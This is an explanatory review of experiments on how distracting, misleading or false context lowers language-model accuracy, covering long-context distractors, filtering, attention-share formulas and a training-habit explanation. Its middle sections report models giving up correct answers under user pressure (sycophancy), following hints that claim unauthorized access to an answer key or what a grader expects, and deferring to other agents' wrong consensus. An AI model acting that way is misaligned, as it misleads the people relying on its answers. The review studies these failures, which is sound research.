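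That rejection rate is suspiciously low. In the retest by Qu and Gomes, both auditing models rejected most of the clauses that a model had written to be irrelevant. NoisyBench's checking instructions are also poorly suited to long documents. They describe the distractor as an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question and require, for example, that it be a date if the right answer is a date.

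The risk that a distractor changes the correct response depends on the task. An essay on number theory is very unlikely to change the answer to a contest problem. In customer service, the right action depends on the company's rules and the customer's circumstances, so a plausible page about refunds might reasonably change what a careful agent does. But flaws in the distractors that Gemini wrote can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's two largest losses, which were on MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, because those tests used their original distractors.

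### Tools help on clean inputs and hurt on noisy ones

Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools, such as a document search and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. These agents did better than the same models without tools on clean inputs, but worse with any of the three kinds of distractor.

The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever looks like tool output, that half-formed ideas taken from distractors reappear in later steps, and that a cluttered context leads agents to call their search tools repeatedly, which brings in more irrelevant text. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. If repeated searching is the cause, the problem gets worse over time, because every unnecessary search makes the next decision harder. Whatever the cause, a developer who compares the two set-ups only on clean inputs will choose the one that does worse on messy inputs.

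### The first drop of ink

In May 2026, Gao and colleagues reported how the damage grows with the share of hard distractors. They mixed the passage containing the answer with other passages to fill contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and varied how many of the other passages were hard distractors. The rest were either the filler about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. Each setting used 200 questions, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

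Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.0% on Natural Questions when its 128,000-token context held only the right passage and filler. Its score fell to 72.5% when hard distractors filled 10% of the context and to 62.5% when they filled 80%. Under the same conditions, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 68.0% to 45.5% and then 30.5%, and the much larger Qwen3-Next 80B fell from 91.5% to 84.5% and then 79.0%. For all three models, more than half of the total drop had already occurred when distractors filled 10% of the context.

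The paper's text reports that Qwen 2.5 7B suffered 58% of its total loss in the first tenth, but that figure matches the Llama scores. The figure calculated from the Qwen scores is 63%.

In a context of 4,000 tokens, the first tenth did no measurable harm. Llama 3.1 8B went from 89.0% to 89.5%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 84.5% to 82.0%. But the passages are 100 to 150 tokens long, so a tenth of this context is only three or four passages, while a tenth of the long one is about a hundred.

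The two context lengths can instead be compared using the same number of hard distractors. About thirty fill the short context and make up 3% of the long one.

| Model | Points lost to about 30 hard distractors, 4,000 tokens | Points lost to about 30 hard distractors, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The number of hard distractors therefore explains much of the difference between short and long contexts, although the same number seems to do somewhat more harm in the longer one. Gao and colleagues cite *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber at Chroma, for the similar finding that distractors do more harm as the context gets longer. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers to select what goes into the context.

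Many systems would pass fewer than a hundred hard distractors to the model from one search. Ten of them, about 1% of the long context, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 1.5 points and Qwen3-Next 80B's by 3.5. Amiraz and colleagues measured a larger drop, 6 to 12 points, from a single passage, probably because their distractors were harder to ignore. They chose passages that a model had already failed to reject, whereas Gao and colleagues found theirs with BM25, an old method that matches keywords. Since stronger searches return more distracting passages, far fewer than a hundred from a modern search might lower scores as much as a hundred found with BM25.

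### What filtering recovers

Many RAG systems filter search results before the model reads them. Gao and colleagues tested how much this helps Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one series of prompts, they started with about 131,000 tokens, 80% from hard distractors and 20% from random passages, and removed hard distractors about 20,000 tokens at a time. In another, they started with the opposite mix and removed random passages.

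As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series, so it hardly mattered which kind of passage was removed. At 27,000 tokens, removing hard distractors was clearly better. At that length, hard distractors made up 3% of the remaining distractors in the series where they were removed and 97% in the other.

Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from the shorter context, and that removing hard distractors helps only when almost none are left. The exact threshold is unclear because the series includes no proportions of hard distractors between 44% and 3%. The results at fixed length suggest that it is below 10% in a long context, since most of the damage is already present at 10%.

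They also shortened the context while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along similar curves in all three cases, which they attribute to length alone. But cutting a context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens with the same mix also removes about four-fifths of the hard distractors, so having fewer distractors could explain the gain equally well.

They advise keeping hard distractors out of the context, even if the search then finds fewer of the relevant passages. A stricter search will sometimes miss the right passage, and the model then has to answer from memory or abstain. The experiments don't measure this effect, because every prompt contained the right passage.

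### Separating length from content

Filler is a better way to test the effect of length, because it adds tokens but almost nothing that could distract from the answer. The table shows accuracy with filler, random passages and hard distractors in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require several connected facts.

| Model and questions | Filler, 4,000 tokens | Filler, 128,000 tokens | Random passages, 128,000 tokens | Hard distractors, 128,000 tokens |
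|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 84.5% | 68.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, Natural Questions | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 86.5% | 70.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 75.5% | 68.5% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, HotpotQA | 88.5% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

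On Natural Questions, nearly all of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's and Qwen3-Next 80B's scores came from the content of the added text rather than its length. Llama 3.1 8B lost two points when filler made the context 32 times longer, and another 25 when hard distractors replaced the filler. Qwen3-Next 80B had no measurable loss from length on either set of questions, but lost 14 to 21 points to hard distractors.

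In other cases, length did hurt. Filler lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on Natural Questions by 16.5 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on HotpotQA by the same amount. These results fit the claim in the title of Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, though how far it holds evidently depends on the model and the task.

The effect of random passages on HotpotQA is harder to explain. At 128,000 tokens, they did about as much harm as hard distractors, even to the 80-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the right passage is easy to find among repetitions of the same few filler sentences, but harder to find among a thousand other Wikipedia passages. If so, random passages do harm by making the model search, which matters more when it has to connect several facts.

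Lee and colleagues have further evidence that context length isn't the only thing that affects scores. When they kept the total length constant, mixtures of different kinds of distractor lowered scores more than any single kind did.

### Real documents and newer models

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, August 2026) made the same comparison with whole documents and more recent models. It used 270 questions that people had written about 85 long documents, such as reports and academic papers. Each model answered from the source document alone, then with two or four added documents on a similar subject, then with two or four random ones.

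Each question's random documents came from the similar documents for other questions, so both kinds shared the same pool and were 10 to 40 pages long. A model screened the similar documents for leaked answers, and people checked the result. With four added documents, the typical prompt was more than 360,000 characters long, or very roughly 90,000 tokens.

| Model | Source alone | Two similar | Two random | Four similar | Four random |
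|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

The losses are small. The largest is about 6 points, a relative drop of 8%, for grok-4.3 with four similar documents. gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower (8 of 270 questions) with two similar documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower (11 questions) with four. gemini-3.5-flash's score hardly changed.

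Luo and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between similar and random documents for gpt-5-mini when they pool both sizes (p = 0.016). But they based their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions, and choosing the most affected of three models makes a chance result more likely. If similar and random documents were equally harmful to all three models, at least one of the three p-values would still be that low about 5% of the time. The scores also come from a single run.

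The similar documents were slightly longer than the random ones, and the difference was about 11% of the total text in the two-document prompts. This explains little of the gap. Going from two random documents to four added much more text and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by only 1.9 points, so the extra length might account for half a point of the three-point gap.

With two random documents added, gpt-5-mini answered one more of the 270 questions correctly than it did with the source alone. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) reported that carefully placed random documents could sometimes improve a model's answers. A difference of one question doesn't support such a benefit, but it suggests that two long, irrelevant documents did this model little harm.

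The contrast with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 38% drop in NoisyBench can't be attributed to newer models alone. Luo and colleagues used real documents with human checks, asked a different kind of question, and told the models to use only the documents and to say so if the answer was missing. They also added at most four distracting documents, while Gao and colleagues added about a thousand short passages. Two of the three models Luo and colleagues tested, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash, are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. They left out a fourth model, claude-sonnet-4.6, because of the cost of the long prompts.

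## Wrong hints and false statements in the context

Most documents in the long-context experiments contained no false claims about the question. Other experiments used misleading cues: a suggested answer, a pattern in the worked examples, the opinion of a user or other models, or a false passage among true ones.

### Suggested answers

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted cues in prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern. In others, a supposed expert suggested an answer. The cues systematically shifted the answers that models at the time gave.

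Young ran a much larger version on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. The share of answers that switched to that option, averaged over the six hints, ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1 switched 41.2% of the time. High accuracy without hints gave little protection, since Qwen3.5-27B got 84.6% of the questions right and MiniMax-M2.5 got 86.8%.

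The kind of hint mattered more than the model. The shares below come from dividing Young's counts by the 5,976 runs for each hint.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 54% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 47% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 34% |
| A data field labelled "answer key" contains this answer | 1,531 | 26% |
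| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 11% |
| No added text, but the wrong option comes first | 186 | 3% |

In the text, Young ranks the professor above the grader, but these counts contradict that ranking. The two strongest hints include a claim to know the official answer, and a human test-taker who believed them would switch too. The shares also overstate the loss of correct answers, because Young includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

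Some answers would switch with any change to the prompt. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) measured this by adding only "Please answer this question:", which changed 1% to 4% of answers. The 3% for reordered options could therefore be noise, unlike the other five rates.

That earlier paper also reports much lower rates for DeepSeek R1, from 4.5% to 18.7% depending on the cue, and no consistent difference between reasoning models and other models. Young's hints were blunter. The professor hint described the answer as well established, and the unauthorized-access hint included an instruction to use the information. A switching rate is therefore little evidence about a model unless the wording of the hint is also reported.

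A hint usually affects a model's reasoning gradually. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that a model had written with a hint in view and pasted longer and longer pieces of it into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer rose over many sentences and seldom jumped at any one of them. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and Siauw, 2026) tried the reverse on models that reason about images. Putting a model's own correct reasoning back recovered 79.2% of the answers lost to a user's wrong claim on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning.

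### A user who disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (October 2026) measured it in eleven frontier models, most of them running without visible reasoning. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already answered, added one line from the user and asked again. They subtracted the changes that occurred in the same conversation without the line.

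The first set of questions was 240 short moral stories, treated as having no correct verdict. A fairly confident contrary opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion moved them by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts moved less for the opinion (13.1 points) than for the challenge (21.7). Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not move. A model that changes its verdicts little under one kind of pressure may therefore change them more under another.

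Models' verdicts shifted most where they were least certain, as an ideal reasoner's would. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts shifted by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its repeated answers were most divided, but they also shifted by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21. The second shift is harder to defend when the user has offered no argument.

On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang could check whether a changed answer was an improvement. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six civil wordings, and roughly 85% to 94% of those replies ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and the contrary opinion made it give up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often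 a model changes its answer would treat both behaviours as the same weakness.

Older and smaller models do worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers when the user objected. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because finding the right answer requires knowledge and abandoning it does not. Counterarguments can change more answers than plain objections. In *Who Flips?* (2026), they reversed 17.5% of the initially correct answers from Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model tested, and 97.3% of those from Llama 3.1 8B.

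### A false passage among true ones

In September 2026, Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, tested what one bad passage does to a model that also has a good one. They started from sets of retrieved passages that supported the right answer and changed one passage in each set. Suppose the question is which building is the world's tallest:

- A conflicting passage names the wrong building, Taipei 101.
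- A negated passage keeps the right name and denies the claim, so it states that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest.
- An adversarial passage moves to a different subject and contradicts nothing, which makes it a hard distractor and not a false statement about the question.

The table shows the accuracy of a model without special training for the task. The model's size isn't stated with the results, but the paper's main base models have eight billion parameters. MedQA consists of medical questions, and the other two sets cover general knowledge.

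| Questions | Good passages only | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (57) | 35.09% | 22.81% | 24.56% | 49.12% |
| NQ-wiki (327) | 32.42% | 24.46% | 29.97% | 54.74% |
| WebQ (264) | 24.24% | 20.45% | 22.35% | 46.21% |

On MedQA, the model got seven fewer of 57 questions right with the conflicting passage and six fewer with the adversarial one, a difference too small to rank the two. Losses were smaller on the larger sets, where the false statement lowered accuracy more than the change of subject did. Even with good passages, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

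Won and colleagues interpret the rise with negated passages as a sign of careless reading rather than improvement. The instructions asked for a single word or term. A negated passage repeats the right name in wording close to the good passage's, so a model that picks a prominent matching name, or relies on what it learned in training, answers correctly while ignoring the "not". The small Falcon model made the same mistake with *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but there it led to a wrong answer. A model that reads this way would also repeat a false report after reading its correction.

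### Other models that agree on a wrong answer

When agents work together, each one's statements enter the others' contexts. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested how this affects 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. Each model first answered a question alone. It then saw the same question with a note of what other AI assistants had supposedly answered, and had to reply immediately.

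The table shows the share of correct answers that the models replaced with the assistants' wrong answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPQA has harder science questions, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers and no options to choose from.

| What the assistants said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
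| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Claims of certainty made the assistants less persuasive. Results varied widely around the averages, from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU with four plain wrong answers. Models with more knowledge were swayed less on the multiple-choice tests, but model size made no difference.

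Some of the switching occurs because the model's correct answer was a lucky guess, which it has no reason to keep. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the answers that models had kept after one assistant gave a wrong answer, four wrong assistants still reversed 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Much of the remaining deference is sensible. On their own, these models answered 9.4% of SimpleQA questions and 36.9% of GPQA questions correctly, so with no indication that the group was wrong, they should usually accept an answer that four assistants agree on.

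### Resisting wrong answers means missing right ones

Hussain and Nielbo therefore also ran the opposite case, in which the model was wrong and four assistants gave the right answer. They call the share of correct answers a model keeps against a wrong group its resistance, and the share of wrong answers it corrects after hearing from a right group its receptivity. They then tried several ways of making models more independent. These are some of the results on MMLU:

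| Added instruction | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Change your answer only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Rely on your own knowledge as a confident expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |

Every instruction that clearly raised resistance lowered receptivity. On each of the three tests, the five quick-answer methods and the case with no instruction fell close to one downward-sloping line. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 models individually on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two tests. The second instruction in the table did not avoid this trade-off, although Hussain and Nielbo had written it specifically to do so.

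The instruction to reconsider raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if cases where the model is right and the group is wrong are at least about twice as common as cases where the model is wrong and the group is right.

A hypothetical example shows why general suspicion achieves so little. An agent receives 100 reports, 80 true and 20 false, and cannot tell from the reports which are false.

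| Policy (invented numbers) | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | False share of what it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Reject half of each kind | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Check each report, with some errors | 75 | 5 | 6% |

The suspicious agent accepts half as many falsehoods, but the reports it accepts are no more reliable, and it also rejects 40 true ones. Suppose each true report accepted earns one point and each false one loses *c* points. Believing everything scores 80 − 20*c*, and rejecting half scores 40 − 10*c*, which is half as much. If *c* is below 4, the agent does better to believe everything. If *c* is above 4, both scores are negative and it should ignore the reports. Rejecting half is never the best policy under this scoring. The third agent does better because it has a way to tell true reports from false ones, such as a second sensor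 or its own calculation.

### Where reasoning helps

A model may be able to provide that check by working out the answer independently. Hussain and Nielbo also told the models to work through each question step by step before answering, while still showing them the assistants' answers. They divided the MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 where it mostly has to recall the answer, such as history and law.

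| Subjects | Resistance, quick answer | Resistance, with reasoning | Receptivity, quick answer | Receptivity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Reasoning was the only method that improved both on derivable subjects. It had no measurable effect on either for recall subjects, since thinking longer about when a treaty was signed gives a model no new evidence of the date. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these groups after seeing the pattern, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but a rater given only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

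A derivable answer helps only if the model can derive it. Many GPQA questions have derivable answers, but these models seldom derived them, and reasoning on GPQA raised resistance by 4.7 points while lowering receptivity by 10.0. Frontier models solve far more such questions, so they may avoid the trade-off on more questions, but this experiment did not include any frontier models.

Other experiments fit the division. The small models in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) resisted wrong hints most often on algebra problems and less often on common-sense questions. On factual questions, reasoning can even do harm. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave models questions drawn from web searches, along with a user's false belief about each one. Initially uncertain answers changed to match the false belief more often with reasoning switched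 on than without it, reaching 56.1% for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao.

A wrong answer misleads models more when it comes with a derivation. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), false expert claims inserted into a chain of reasoning lowered accuracy by only 3% on average. Frontier models mostly resisted them, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 17%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used probability exercises and supported each wrong answer with a plausible solution that another model had produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which were among the best on the plain exercises, became highly vulnerable to these wrong answers.

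Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or another tool to provide the missing check on facts that a model can't derive, though they did not test this. The tool would have to use a source independent of the original claim, because a search that returned the same false statement would only make it seem better supported.

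## Explanations from attention and from training

The two main explanations for why extra text misleads models are that a distractor takes attention away from the text the model needs, and that training teaches models to use whatever text is in their context.

### How attention works

Before producing each token, a model gives every earlier token a score for how much it matters at that point. It uses the softmax function to turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the total is fixed, any weight that a distractor gains comes from the rest of the text.

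Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a needed passage that scores 9, a hard distractor that scores 8 and a weak distractor, such as filler, that scores 1. If each passage counts as a single item, they divide the attention like this:

| Passage | Score | e to the power of the score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed passage | 9 | 8,103 | 73% |
| Hard distractor | 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
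| Weak distractor | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02% |

If there are 100 distractors with these scores, the needed passage gets 97% of the attention when all are weak, 21% when ten are hard, and less than 3% when all are hard.

### The formula for the needed passage's share

Add up the exponentiated scores of all the tokens in the needed passage and call the total G. Let W, H and O be the same totals for the weak distractors, the hard distractors and other text such as the instructions. The needed passage's share is G / (G + W + H + O). Dividing the top and bottom by G gives:

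share = 1 / (1 + W/G + H/G + O/G)

If a proportion p of the distracting text is hard, this becomes the formula that Gao and colleagues use:

share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

- **a** is the value W/G would have if all the distractors were weak. It equals T × e^(−L), where L is the needed passage's lead in score over weak distractors, and T is the length of all the distractors divided by the length of the needed passage.
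- **b** is the value H/G would have if all the distractors were hard. The calculation is the same, but with the smaller lead over hard distractors.
- **c** is O/G, the contribution of the other text.

In the paper, T is the number of distractor tokens, not divided by the length of the needed passage. This makes a and b too large by the same factor, so the ratio b/a doesn't change.

Suppose hard distractors score 4 points higher than weak ones. Then b/a is e⁴, so each hard token takes about 55 times as much attention as a weak one. In a large context where distractors take almost all the attention, the 1 and the c are too small to matter. The needed passage then keeps this fraction of the share it had without hard distractors:

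1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

| Hard distractors, as a proportion of all distractors | Part of the original share that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

Most of the loss comes early because each hard distractor adds the same amount to the denominator, D, and a fixed addition matters less as D grows. The slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D², so when D has doubled, the next distractor takes away only a quarter as much. This resembles the accuracy results at 128,000 tokens, where the first tenth often caused more than half of the total loss.

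### What the measured scores show

The argument depends on hard distractors scoring much higher than weak ones. Gao and colleagues checked this in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. A model calculates attention separately in many components called attention heads, and the researchers looked only at the 1% to 2% of heads that contribute most to retrieving relevant text.

In the 8B model, the needed passage scored about 7 to 10 points above the filler but only 2 to 3 above the hard distractors. Hard distractors scored an average of 5.83 points above filler, so a hard token received about 340 times as much attention weight as a filler token. In the 1B model, this gap was 6.52 points. The gap would probably be smaller if random Wikipedia passages replaced the filler.

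If the needed passage's attention score is 2.5 points higher than that of hard distractors and 8.3 points higher than that of filler, which is within the measured range, about 12 hard distractors, each as long as the needed passage, would take half of the attention. It would take about 4,000 filler passages to do the same.

These leads may also explain why the first tenth of hard distractors did no measurable harm in the shorter contexts. If the leads are the same at both lengths, and the instructions take a negligible share, the formula gives:

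| Context | Share with no hard distractors | With 10% hard | With all hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, about 30 passages | 99% | 80% | 29% |
| 128,000 tokens, about 1,000 passages | 81% | 11% | 1% |

But the share of attention a model gives a passage does not directly measure its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 62% of the Natural Questions correctly when every distractor in the long context was hard. Accuracy also doesn't always fall most at the start. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, Qwen3-Next 80B lost 18 points at 128,000 tokens, but only 4 of them in the first tenth. The formula also gives every token in a passage the passage's average score, whereas a model may attend mainly to a few words.

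Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen attention in Llama 3.1 8B by dividing all the attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them. According to the formula, this should give the needed passage a larger share of attention, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They argue that the change disrupted the model because it had learned to work with unscaled scores. They may be right, but they still have no evidence that shifting attention to the needed passage improves the answers.

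### Near-identical decoys

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about the highest-scoring distractor. If distractors' scores vary at random, a larger set is more likely to include one that scores high enough to crowd out the needed passage. If each distractor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, the needed passage would survive 100 distractors about 90% of the time, 1,000 distractors about 37% of the time, and 10,000 almost never.

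They tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. One sentence in the context gave a secret code, and the model had to report it. Some of the 50 other sentences were decoys, identical to the true sentence except for the number. They ran 15 trials at each point. The last column shows how often a random guess among the matching codes would be right.

| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Accuracy | Random guess |
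|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Accuracy stayed at 100% with less similar distractors, both when the other sentences gave numbers with a different label, such as "backup code", and when up to 400 sentences of unrelated filler surrounded the true sentence.

With 15 trials, the 67% result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 38% to 88%. A bigger problem is that once the decoys were added, nothing in the context showed which code was correct. Any reader would have had to guess, and the model's results are close to guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about distraction.

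In another of their experiments, the model received 300 records and a question with a definite answer about one fictional character, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle. When the other records were about unrelated objects, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. When the other records had the same wording but named different characters, Claude answered 32 of 36 correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60. About a third of all calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, which may have skewed its results.

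Two results don't fit a simple attention account well. On that account, records about characters with the same surname should compete more strongly, but Claude made no mistakes with them and GPT-4.1 made one. GPT-4.1 also cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong, so it had found the right text but used it incorrectly.

### The same problem, presented differently

Psychologists who study cognitive load separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty added by its presentation. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) applies this distinction in its benchmark, CogLoadBench, which keeps each problem and its answer fixed while changing the presentation.

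They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: three Qwen3 models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 200 problems of each type for each kind of change. The maths problems resemble school exercises. In the chain problems, one invented substance turns into another over five steps, and the model has to trace the last back to the first. In the analogy problems, the model has to work out a rule from examples, such as putting an exclamation mark before a pair of letters, and apply it to a new pair.

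The table shows average accuracy before and after each change.

| Change | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 other problems added | 89.3% → 86.8% | 93.3% → 90.8% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| Dissimilar distractors replaced with similar ones | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Extra task of counting the word "the" | 88.3% → 82.2% | 97.2% → 94.8% | 45.0% → 40.8% |
| One explicit detail left for the model to infer | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |
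| Statements shuffled within each problem | 89.5% → 76.3% | 97.9% → 95.4% | 49.7% → 29.0% |
| Statements shuffled across problems | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |

Distractors did the most harm in the analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. In the chains, similar distractors did no harm, probably because the question names a substance that identifies the right chain.

The analogy results may exaggerate the weakness, though. The models are told that one rule applies, but not which examples belong with the question. When the other examples are on the same subject and follow a different rule, choosing that rule is a reasonable mistake. The models' 21.0% accuracy with similar distractors is below the 33% expected from picking one of the three possible rules at random, which suggests they often followed the more numerous distractors.

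Shuffling together statements from ten problems produced the largest drop in maths, 34.4 points. Each statement kept a label with its problem and step number, so the model could still have put the problem back together, but that takes more than finding a passage. The attention formula can't explain the drop because it has no term for order.

### A score for internal load

Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of this difficulty inside the models. They took 30 measurements of a model's internal activity as it read a prompt, such as how strong the activity was and how much it changed from layer to layer. They then trained a small neural network on these measurements to tell the harder presentation of a problem from the easier one.

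The network's output is the load score. Given a harder and an easier presentation of problems it had not seen, the network scored the harder one higher almost every time for added problems, extra tasks and shuffled statements, 92% of the time for similar distractors, and 71% of the time for missing details. Guessing would give 50%. The result for added problems is unimpressive because prompt length alone identifies them perfectly.

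The score hardly changed when the problems became harder, even though accuracy fell by 17 points in maths and 57 in analogies. It therefore seems to detect how a problem is presented rather than how hard it is. But when the researchers left one kind of change out of the training data, the score did no better than chance at detecting extra tasks or missing details. The models don't appear to have a single internal state that corresponds to being distracted.

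The researchers tested whether lowering the score would improve answers by adjusting the internal activity of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B while the models read. On questions about scientific papers and legal contracts, the average gain was 0.42 points of F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. On the same kinds of questions, adding many irrelevant documents or contract excerpts had lowered F1 by 22 to 27 points on average across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The adjustment therefore recovers very little of the loss, and the small gain is weak evidence that the measured activity causes the errors.

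### The habit of using everything

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in existing text, then train it further, partly on problems with known answers. School exercises rarely contain numbers that the solution doesn't use, and writers seldom mention what doesn't matter. The philosopher Paul Grice made "be relevant" one of his maxims of conversation, and listeners normally assume that speakers follow it. A model that treats every statement as relevant will therefore usually predict the text well and get the right answer.

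Training can even favour this habit over careful checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 of 100 exercises require every number they contain. A solver that always uses every number gets 98 right. Another solver always spots the unneeded numbers but wrongly discards a needed one in 3 of the 98, and gets 97 right. Training on these exercises slightly favours the first solver, which would fail every problem in a test like GSM-IC if it kept the habit.

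The wrong answers to the kiwi problem fit this explanation well, because the models that subtracted the five small kiwis had kept all the information they needed but also used an irrelevant number. Mirzadeh and colleagues propose a stronger version of the same idea, claiming that models copy solution patterns from their training data.

The habit does less to explain why long contexts lower accuracy. Filler about grass and sky lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy even though it contains nothing a model could use in an answer. The evidence for the habit is also indirect, since none of these experiments changed a model's training data.

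### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible, because training also determines the attention scores. A model that has learned to use every number, for example, could give high scores to any sentence that contains one. The explanations differ on whether a distracted model loses the information it needs, or has that information but also uses irrelevant material.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ordinary exercises and one on exercises with many irrelevant details. If habit is the cause, the second copy should resist even new kinds of distractor, however many there are. If competition for attention is the cause, the second copy should still lose some accuracy, and lose more as the number of hard distractors grows.

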